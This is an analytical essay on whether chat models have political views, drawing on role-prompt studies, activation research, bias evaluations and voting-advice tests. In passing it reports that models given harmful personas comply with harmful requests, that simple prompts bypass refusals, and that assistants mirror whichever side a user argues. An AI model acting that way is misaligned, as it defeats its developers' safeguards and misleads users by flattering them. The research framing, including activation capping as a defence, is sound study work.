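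Even the effect of the ideology label depended on its wording. When the profiles gave the rating as a bare number, the proposals that divided left from right among the simulated Chileans were close to the reverse of those that divided real ones (a correlation of −0.44). When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added the words "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of the scale, the correlation rose to +0.41. The simulated people were still clustered just as tightly, and in Chile slightly more so.

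Role prompts can move a model far along the familiar left-right spectrum, but the model has much more trouble producing the mix of opinions that actual voters hold.

### The actor objection

One objection to this argument is that playing a part on instruction shows a model's understanding of the part, rather than its own politics. If an actor played Lenin one night and Margaret Thatcher the next, averaging the performances wouldn't reveal how the actor votes, and the contrast wouldn't show that the actor has no politics. Bućan and colleagues describe an experiment by Batzner and colleagues in which six commercial models answered 418 German voting-advice statements as the leaders of parliamentary groups. The models shifted towards the positions of the parties they were representing. This tests their knowledge of German politics, and a model with firm views of its own could pass.

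An actor can voice views they don't hold, so a large shift in a model's answers under a role prompt doesn't prove that the model has no position of its own. But this comparison doesn't refute the view of Shanahan and colleagues, who deny that there is a self behind the roles a model plays. An actor's friends can find out what the actor thinks outside the theatre. A chat model's only candidate for such a self is its default persona, and a role prompt replaces that persona instead of testing it.

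Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that answers shifted when users merely described themselves as liberal or conservative. These shifts are harder to explain as acting, because nobody had asked the model to play any part other than the assistant. The model could still have settled views, since people who have them also soften them for an audience.

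## Whether the default assistant's position is more than one role among many

If any part of a chat model holds a political position of its own, it is the default persona. A company worked hard to build that character, and most users never see another. But on Shanahan and colleagues' view of role-play, the default may be only the character a network plays when nobody names a different one. In that case, its liberal answers would be no more the model's own than the answers it gives when playing a retired farmer.

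Both sides can accept that the default assistant's position usually leans left and that a role prompt can move it. They disagree about whether the default has a status that other roles lack. Some of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning, and some from looking inside the network.

### Before and after tuning

A base model has no default persona, so comparing it with its tuned version helps show what the tuning added. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with three families of models, using the policy questions from their two surveys of American voters. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers took its most common answer to each question and placed it on the voters' left-right scale. Tuning moved every model to the left:

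| Model | Points moved left, 2022 survey | Points moved left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models mostly scored within about a point of Americans who identify with neither party. Llama was the exception, scoring −1.73 on the 2022 survey, between a weak and a strong Democrat. The tuned versions clustered around −2.75 on the same survey, close to the average strong Democrat at −3.06.

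Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduced the lean or substantially amplified it. That fits Qwen and Falcon well, but it fits Llama less well because the base version's score in 2022 was already more than 60 per cent of the tuned version's. Tuning also had uneven effects on Sakhawat and colleagues' two Llama 3 models, moving one much further left than the other.

A base model's score near the centre is also hard to interpret. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other three usually gave the same answer in both orders, but so would a model that answered "Support" to everything. Such a model could score near the centre on a survey that mixes liberal and conservative proposals without holding any political positions. Tuning may therefore have given these models political positions when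 they had few before, rather than shifting them from moderate positions to liberal ones.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of tuning is responsible, because it treats training on example replies and training on human preferences as one step. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, suggests that a leftward lean could come from raters who were themselves further left or from training text in which progressive framing is more common. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models tuned on human preferences agree most with liberal, well-educated people on high incomes. We would expect this if such people had done the rating, but a match in opinions doesn't establish who the raters were.

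### Two findings that seem to conflict

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that tuning made the models' answers less mixed. The three base models had a variance at or above the median voter's, and tuning lowered it to the level of strong partisans. The researchers suggest that tuning organises a model's positions into a more coherent profile. But variance here measures only how lopsided the answers are, so the drop is partly the same finding as the move to the left.

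Moore and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found that base models were more consistent than tuned ones, especially across related questions on one topic. On controversial American topics, the base version of Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the tuned version. Its inconsistency also varied less between topics. It was about 0.1 on women's rights and 0.2 on euthanasia, compared with 0 and 0.4 for the tuned version. The one exception was that the tuned Llama 3 was more consistent across rewordings of the same question.

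One of the two studies measures how lopsided a model's answers are across a whole survey, while the other measures how consistent they are between questions on a single topic. A model could take the liberal side on nearly every issue in a survey and still give contradictory answers to two questions about euthanasia.

Because it compares probabilities rather than final answers, Moore and colleagues' measure is also lenient towards a model that never commits itself. Suppose a model answers two questions about euthanasia, and its probability of supporting it changes as follows:

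| First question | Second question | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.04 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.12 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.46 |

The more likely answer switches sides in every row, but the first row's score is close to zero. The second row's score equals the average for the base version of Llama 3. That average is consistent with a lot of switching, but it doesn't show how often the base model's preferred answer switched.

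Tuning might therefore have made the models take firmer positions, usually liberal ones. That would make their survey answers more lopsided and make any reversal within a topic count for more. Both findings could then be right without either being evidence of constraint.

### Taking the role away

The main survey by Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be an American voter, so its results could describe that role rather than the default persona. To check, they ran the survey again with five other instructions. Three reworded the voter role, one dropped it, and one asked the model to answer as a large language model. They compared each set of answers with the original using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

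kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model supports half of the proposals each time, two unrelated sets of answers would agree 50 per cent of the time. Agreement of 85 per cent would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.7.

The researchers found that removing the voter role from the prompt changed the answers no more than replacing "pretend" with a word like "imagine". Asking the models to answer "as an LLM" had a larger effect, and several declined to take sides. Among those that still answered most of the questions, the average kappa was above 0.6.

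When asked to play an American voter, most of these models gave much the same answers as they did without a role, well to the left of the median voter's. The default persona seems to fill in whatever a role prompt leaves open. Most of Bernardelle and colleagues' invented biographies also ended up on the libertarian left, which is consistent with this. A role such as the retired farmer has no such influence on other roles, which is a reason to treat the default as special, although a prompt that specifies a political outlook can still override it.

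The averages cover only the 33 of 43 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every instruction. Some of the excluded models answer as a voter but refuse to answer as themselves, and for those it is least clear that the default assistant has a position at all.

### Where the assistant sits among other characters

Survey answers can't show whether a network represents its default persona differently from the other characters it plays. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by examining activations in tuned versions of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

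The study began with 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a hive, and five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another model then judged whether each reply adopted the role fully, adopted it partly while still admitting to being an AI, or ignored it.

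For every role with at least ten successful replies, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer across all the words in those replies. This average, called a role vector, is a list of numbers that represents the character. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so one role could have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463.

Principal component analysis then found the main ways in which the vectors differed. The first component had bards, ghosts and other fantastical or theatrical figures at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles fell in nearly the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were harder to name and varied more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager.

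Finally, Lu and colleagues placed the default persona on this map, using the model's replies to the same questions when it had no assigned role. They scaled each component so that the two most extreme roles were 1 apart, then measured the default persona's distance from the nearer end. The distance was only 0.03 on the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 (the midpoint) on the next nine.

The first component seems to measure how much a character resembles a helpful professional, and tuning pushes the assistant hard in that direction. There is less reason for tuning to make the assistant unusually solitary, blunt or informal, which would explain its middling positions on the other components. The study's design may have strengthened this pattern. The data included partial performances, in which the model still said it was an AI, so closeness to the assistant was likely to be one of the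 main differences between vectors.

The default assistant is therefore on the same map as the other characters, close to the "generalist", which supports the view that it is a role. But it is an unusual role, because the largest difference among the other characters is roughly how far they are from it.

Much of this structure probably predates tuning. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default persona's average activations minus the average for the fully performed roles. They then steered two base models by adding this direction to their activations as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The steered completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Tuning seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the network had already learned from its training text.

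### Drifting from the default, and holding a model near it

The default persona often survives a mild role prompt. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose.

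Models also moved along the axis without steering. The researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the default when asked for help with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about whether the model was conscious. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

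In one conversation, Qwen began by following a prompt to play an information broker involved in insider trading. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, though nobody had told it to drop the role. It then refused a harmful request about half the time, after complying with earlier ones. We would expect this if the default assistant were the character a model falls back on, but a single conversation is weak evidence.

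To hold a model near the default, Lu and colleagues set a floor on its position along the axis. If *h* is the list of activations at a layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* the floor, they replaced *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h*·*v* is the model's current position. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the formula moves the activations 2 units towards the assistant. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. The researchers applied the formula at several layers at once and called it activation capping.

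The researchers tested capping on prompts that assign the model a role likely to go along with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut the rate by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

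None of these experiments measured politics. A socialist consultant and a libertarian one might be equally close to the assistant end of the axis, in which case a model's politics could change completely without any drift from the default. Researchers could test this by giving a model a strongly political role, holding it near the assistant end and asking it about tax and abortion. If its answers returned to the default's usual ones, the lean would be tied to the persona, but if they stayed in role, the assistant persona could exist without the lean.

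The default assistant may be a different character in different languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They compared the axes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two independent extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969. The other languages' similarity to English averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one.

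Noise explains only part of the gap, because two separate Swahili extractions agreed with each other at 0.886. The translations may be a weakness, because a language model produced them and nobody checked them by hand. Yoo and colleagues suggest that text in different languages may describe assistants and AI systems differently, so that the network learns somewhat different assistants from each language. They didn't measure politics either, but their result is a reason not to assume that Swahili speakers meet the same default persona that was tested in English.

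### A scale for other people's politics

Political outlook also has a direction inside these networks. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for it in three small chat models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians who served from 2019 to 2021, and started the model's reply with "In 2019, [politician's name] said that".

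At that point, they recorded the activations of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. For each head, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of its activations that predicts the politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale based on votes in Congress. They fitted the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the rest.

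Rankings from the best single heads had correlations of about 0.85 with the unseen politicians' real positions. Since the two parties barely overlap on this scale, much of that correlation could come from party membership alone. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but put each party's members in random order would score about 0.75, so the best heads also seem to capture some of the differences within parties. Probes that could fit curved relationships did hardly any better.

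Kim and colleagues then had the models write as news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. In Llama 2, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. The direction therefore captures more than a memorised list of politicians. The researchers could also make the models' responses to the same prompt more liberal or more conservative by altering the activity of the most predictive heads.

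This shows that the networks have a scale for political outlooks and use it when they write, but not that they hold a position on it. Kim and colleagues found the direction by having each model write as hundreds of politicians, from Ilhan Omar on the left to Rand Paul on the right, and a network needs some such scale to tell them apart. Political journalists could rank the same politicians whatever their own views. The finding is good evidence that a model can represent many positions, as the role-play view predicts, but it is also compatible with a default assistant that has a fixed place on the scale.

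Tam went further and tried to remove the scale. She used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Given one tweet from each party, a probe on the model's activations scored the Republican one higher 94.5 per cent of the time. When asked outright which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right only 64.4 per cent of the time. Tam attributes part of that gap to tweets with no political content, such as holiday greetings.

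Pushing the activations along this direction could reverse a stance. The opening "Medicare for All would" led to praise for universal coverage when Tam pushed left, and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she pushed right. The second completion presented its words as a quotation from a real Republican congressman, which she could not trace. On other prompts, the push changed only the style. Llama opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way she pushed, citing a Democratic senator in one case and medical associations in the other.

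Removing this direction did not make every completion neutral, which suggests that the default's lean is more than its position along that direction. A prompt about Bernie Sanders did produce a plain description of his career, but the completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left, and the one about Medicare for All came out conservative. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the network, that partisanship may take up more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what she had removed. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, researchers can't infer a model's default politics from its position along a single direction.

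## Whether a model that declines to take sides still has a position

Many chat assistants respond to a question about abortion by setting out the arguments on each side without taking a side. A questionnaire that allows only "agree" or "disagree" rules out that response. Researchers then have to decide whether the forced answer reveals a position the model already had or creates one.

A model that declines to take sides may be withholding a view or may not have one. A civil servant who won't discuss politics at work may still vote for the same party at every election, but someone who has never thought about a local planning dispute has no view to withhold. If a pollster insists on answers, the civil servant's should favour the same side however the questions are worded, while the other person's will depend on the wording. Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers changed when nobody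 forced them to choose, which is a reason to suspect that some forced answers don't reflect a settled view. Assistants also differ widely in how often they hold back, as the neutral answers in Bućan and colleagues' baseline test showed.

### What the developers aim for and test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when several are legitimate, and refusing to engage without a good reason. A model that declined every political question would therefore count as biased by OpenAI's criteria.

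The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 (no bias) to 1. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 at worst and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the responses that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. Charged liberal prompts drew more bias than charged conservative ones, and expressing a personal opinion was among the most common failings.

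OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of those could show bias and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic trains Claude towards a written list of character traits, some of which appear in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to be generally willing to offer opinions but to withhold them on subjects such as abortion, gun control, political parties and immigration. These traits are rules about what to say, and a model could follow them whether or not it would favour one side if it gave its opinion.

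Anthropic tested chat models with 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The requests in each pair came from opposite political sides of the same topic, for example asking for a persuasive essay for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on whether both requests got equally good help, whether the model acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9 per cent.

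The conditions weren't equal because Claude ran with a system prompt instructing it to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. A Claude grader might also favour Claude, although GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched the grader's 92 per cent of the time.

A high even-handedness score means that a model helps both sides equally well, which a model with a strong political lean could also do. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far to the left of Grok 4 on economics in Sakhawat and colleagues' Political Compass results, yet the two models' even-handedness scores are almost equal.

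It can also be hard to say whether a non-committal response is even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, as the grader, sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one was neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The neutral response takes no side, but the two users get unequal help.

Anthropic now reports on political bias in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, it describes the model as substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. The model still gave many one-sided answers when a newspaper tested it that June.

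### Thirty words or fewer

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put 30 political questions to six models for the Washington Post. The questions came from the study of perceived slant by Hall and his coauthors. Harrison reports that Americans in that study judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The subjects included the death penalty, the electoral college and corporate spending on elections.

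Schaul used the developer interface (API) and a system prompt that told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. He read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, he asked every question five times and had another model code the answers. That model's coding matched his in 98 per cent of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed about the same.

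Business Today gives the full results for four of the models:

| Model | Left-leaning only | Both | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The other two models also leaned left. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its answers. The figure was 50 per cent for Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative.

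Grok and Gemini both average −0.07 when a left-only answer scores −1, a right-only answer +1 and an answer with both sides 0. But Gemini presents both sides almost every time, while Grok takes one side on nearly three-quarters of the questions, splitting those answers roughly evenly between left and right. The Decoder points out that Grok's right-only answers included one on transgender rights, which matched the public stance of its owner, Elon Musk.

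OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the test's findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude generally has more room for context.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's point about length. The post reports a replication on two of the models that removed the test's constraints one after another. The last step dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

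| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Much of the Post's result therefore came from the format and the choice of questions. Without the system prompt, Claude gave one-sided answers only to fringe questions, where the "left-leaning" answer is often one that most conservatives share.

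The replication also had two newer models judge whether each answer favoured a side, because counting the arguments in an answer doesn't show whether the model prefers one of them. Under the most lenient conditions, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left, though most gave serious consideration to the right. For Claude, the figure was 29.5 per cent. The judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that made the models under test, but they agreed closely. GPT-5.5 seems to have a mild lean that persists even when it is free to give a balanced answer. The evidence for a lean in Claude is much weaker.

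The fringe questions pose another problem for a policy of balance. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquest, which was that it could strengthen the American economy. A model that presents two sides of everything treats conquest as an open question. To avoid that, a model has to judge which questions reasonable people disagree about, and that judgement is partly political even if the model takes no side on the questions it leaves open.

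### Told to name a candidate

Voting in a two-candidate race is an especially restrictive forced choice because it doesn't allow degrees of agreement. In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent.

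Those results came through the API. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI called this significant because most people use the models through the consumer versions. Parikh said that simple prompts could bypass the refusals, and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

A party-line vote is weak evidence of how far left or right a model is. Suppose a model agrees with the Democrat on six issues out of ten in every race and with the Republican on the other four. If it always chooses the candidate it agrees with more, it will choose the Democrat every time. A model that ignored the issues and favoured the Democratic label would do the same. To tell these two cases apart, researchers could describe the candidates' policies without naming their parties, or swap the labels.

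In Convovo's searches, GPT looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes ignored their Republican opponents entirely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the research. This hints that GPT chose by party rather than by comparing the candidates' policies. Grok was more likely to look up both candidates, and more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican was caught up in a scandal, so it wasn't following the party label alone.

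The two models also drew on different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh turned off web search and repeated the test on 30 races:

| Model, without web search | Democrat | Republican | Declined |
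|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

GPT's lean doesn't depend on what it finds online. Grok's choice of Republicans apparently does, but the sources may not be the original cause, because Grok writes its own search queries. It looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look up health care and abortion. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. If these were instructions, they could have influenced the searches. Giving both models the same documents would better test how much the sources matter.

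Earlier versions of Grok may have behaved differently. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) reports uploading ballots and getting Democratic recommendations, though this is an anecdote from a conservative outlet.

The sources a model searches can shift its recommendations in unexpected directions. Miyazaki and Hall tested the voting advice that models gave during Japan's 2026 Lower House election. According to Stanford APARC, a centre for research on Asia, models made more left-leaning recommendations when they could search X, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from American experience. Models also retrieved the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classified it as ordinary news media.

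Convovo's prompt said nothing about the voter, so any preference for a party had to come from the models themselves. *LLMs as voting advice machines* instead tested whether models could match voters to parties. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended Democrats 45.0 per cent of the time and Republicans 48.3 per cent, and refused 6.7 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7 per cent. Most models avoided answering unless the voter was a very good fit for one party. A model can therefore give balanced advice when it knows what a voter wants and still favour one party when it doesn't.

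### A rule about answering or a cover for a lean

An assistant that declines to take sides may be following a consistent policy about which questions to answer, which doesn't require an underlying political position. Its reticence may instead hide a political lean that appears in its answers to less direct questions.

Some of the behaviour does look like a policy. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT wouldn't tell a West Virginia voter how to vote but offered to compare candidates on criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude recommended Karen Bass for mayor after a liberal voter asked for progressive groups' guides and strategic advice. The recommendation followed from what the voter wanted, so it isn't good evidence of what Claude would choose.

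*MillStone* shows how uneven such a policy can be. It first asked models to choose between two positions on an issue without giving them any arguments. Claude Opus 4 refused 37.8 per cent of the time on abortion, 68.9 per cent on sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement) and 83.3 per cent on gun control. All three fall under subjects on which Anthropic trains Claude to withhold its opinion, but that doesn't explain why the model refused more than twice as often on gun control as on abortion.

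Claude refused far less once the prompt included arguments. Its earlier refusals may have concealed a political lean, or the task may have changed, since a model that won't volunteer an opinion might still judge which of the arguments it is given is better. If a hidden lean were responsible, the model should keep choosing the same side whichever arguments it sees. In *MillStone*, the arguments changed the models' stances on many issues, so an answer given after reading them often isn't a position the model already held.

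ChatGPT's restriction on recommending candidates loosened after the 2026 midterms. A team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had people in five states with close Senate races question ChatGPT through their own accounts. Some named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked which candidate to vote for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election. About a week afterwards, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it recommended one in 34 of 616.

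Most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats. They were just as common with ChatGPT's memory of the user turned off, so they weren't simply tailored to what it had stored. This fits the idea that a rule about upcoming votes masks a political lean, and the lean is in the same direction as in the Post's and Convovo's tests of GPT models. The evidence is still thin because the results are preliminary, the change of tense may have mattered more than the date, and Democrats may have matched some of the priorities better. Even after the election, ChatGPT recommended nobody in about 94 per cent of its answers.

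Indirect questions can also make a model seem to have a hidden position that it doesn't have. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Another model played the user for five turns. It kept pressing the assistant for an opinion in one set of conversations, and in the other it argued a case without ever asking for one.

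The simulated user supported the claim in some conversations, opposed it in others and was undecided in the rest. An assistant with its own position should reach the same verdict each time rather than change sides to match the user. The median rate of this mirroring was 50 per cent when the user asked for an opinion and 79 per cent when the user argued. Most assistants that seemed to have opinions when asked directly ended up agreeing with whichever side the user took in a debate.

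In one of the debates, Claude Opus 4.6 first responded cautiously to a user who wanted Brazil to decriminalise abortion. By the fourth turn, it had dropped its counter-arguments and called the user's case strong. This transcript would be good evidence that the model had a hidden liberal view only if the model had also resisted a user who argued the other side.

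## Whether questionnaire answers predict votes on real policies and writing on political issues

Most studies of chat models' politics use questions written to measure political opinions. Outside research, people are more likely to ask a model about a proposal on their ballot or have it write a letter to a newspaper. If a model has an ideology, its questionnaire answers should help predict how it handles those requests.

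Questionnaire answers might predict models' overall lean, so that models scoring left of centre also vote with the left on real bills. They might also predict how models compare with each other, so that the model furthest left on the questionnaire is also furthest left elsewhere. If every model moved the same distance to the right when voting on bills, their overall lean would change but their order wouldn't.

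### Sixty-six models and 48 referendums

Switzerland is a good place to test this because its citizens vote on national proposals several times a year and its parties publish voting recommendations. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the independent researcher Joel Barmettler gave models both Smartvote, the country's main voting-advice questionnaire, and the official descriptions of real referendum proposals.

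Smartvote asks, for example, whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler used its 67 policy questions and scored the four possible answers as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) and 100 (yes). He then compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

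If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician answers "rather no", their answers differ by 50 points and their agreement on that question is 75 per cent. If one answers a full yes and the other a full no, their agreement is zero.

The models were to the left of the average member. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another 92.3 per cent on average, compared with 88.6 per cent for politicians within a party. Barmettler also ranked the six main parties from left to right and correlated that ranking with a model's agreement with each party. A model whose agreement fell with each party further right would score −1. The eight leading models that he later compared on referendums averaged −0.77.

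The referendum test used 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, the models read a short official summary in German and answered Yes or No. Barmettler tested nine models but dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro from the comparison because it refused 98 per cent of the time. He measured how often each of the other eight voted as each party had recommended. The average correlation between this agreement and the parties' left-right order rose to +0.34.

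A model can have a positive correlation without leaning right. Suppose a model agreed most with the Centre party, followed by the Liberals, the Green Liberals, the Greens, the right-wing People's Party and finally the Social Democrats. Its correlation would be 0.37, even though its closest party is in the middle. The real results looked broadly like this, and five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

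All eight models shifted in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to shift either way, the probability of this would be 2/256, or 0.008, which is the p-value Barmettler reports. Eight models is a small sample, but chance is a poor explanation for the shift.

The questionnaire also failed to predict how the models differed from one another. Across the eight models, left-right position on the questionnaire had a correlation of only −0.25 with how much more a model agreed with the Social Democrats than with the People's Party on referendums (p = 0.55). This is much weaker evidence, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly −0.8 to +0.6, and the models' questionnaire positions varied little. A larger and more varied set of models might still show a relationship.

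### Models that vote No

Part of the shift may come from status quo bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as a preference for the current state of affairs over the alternatives. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree less with the left, even if it is no more conservative than before.

Two of the eight models turned down nearly everything. Barmettler classified 23 of the proposals as ones where Yes was the progressive answer and 17 as ones where it was the conservative answer:

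| Model | No to progressive proposals | No to conservative proposals | Yes votes, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% | 8 |

Grok's votes on the conservative proposals show that it is not a firm conservative, though its votes on the progressive proposals alone would make it look like one.

The few Yes votes weren't random, though. Voters approved 22 of the 48 proposals, based on the models' published Yes rates and how often they matched the results. All three of Grok's Yes votes and all eight of Mistral's went to proposals that passed. The chance that eight proposals picked at random would all have passed is less than one in a thousand. The two models' votes reflected either something that also persuaded Swiss voters or information about some of the results.

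It is also unclear whether these models favour existing laws or just the word "No", since a No vote in these referendums leaves the law as it is. Asking whether the current law should stay would show which. The models' consistency across Switzerland's four national languages ranged from 50 per cent of votes for Mistral to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4. Mistral voted Yes 17 per cent of the time in German but 82 per cent in Romansh. The Romansh figure is shaky because Mistral refused 42 per cent of the questions in that language, but a real preference for existing laws shouldn't depend on the language.

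Swiss voters often vote No as well. According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, they rejected 208 of the 234 popular initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by petition, between 1848 and 2024. They accepted 123 of the 210 laws that parliament had passed and opponents had challenged. A model trained on a lot of text about Swiss politics might reasonably predict that an initiative will fail.

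A tendency to vote No can't explain the whole shift, because the other six models voted Yes 45 to 65 per cent of the time and also moved away from the left.

### Why the two tests disagree

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models agree with progressive principles but become more cautious when a specific bill spells out the trade-offs. It is a plausible idea, but the experiment changed several other things at the same time:

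| | Questionnaire | Referendums, main version |
|---|---|---|
| Information given | Question, background, arguments for and against | Short official summary |
| Possible answers | Four | Two |
| Compared with | Answers of individual politicians | Official party recommendations |
| Could a model know the result? | No result to know | Yes, for votes held before its training ended |

Exposure to trade-offs can't by itself explain why the models leaned left on the questionnaire but voted like centrists, because they saw arguments on both sides when they answered the questionnaire and only a summary when they voted. The questionnaire isn't especially abstract either, since one of its items, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs, is as specific as many ballot proposals.

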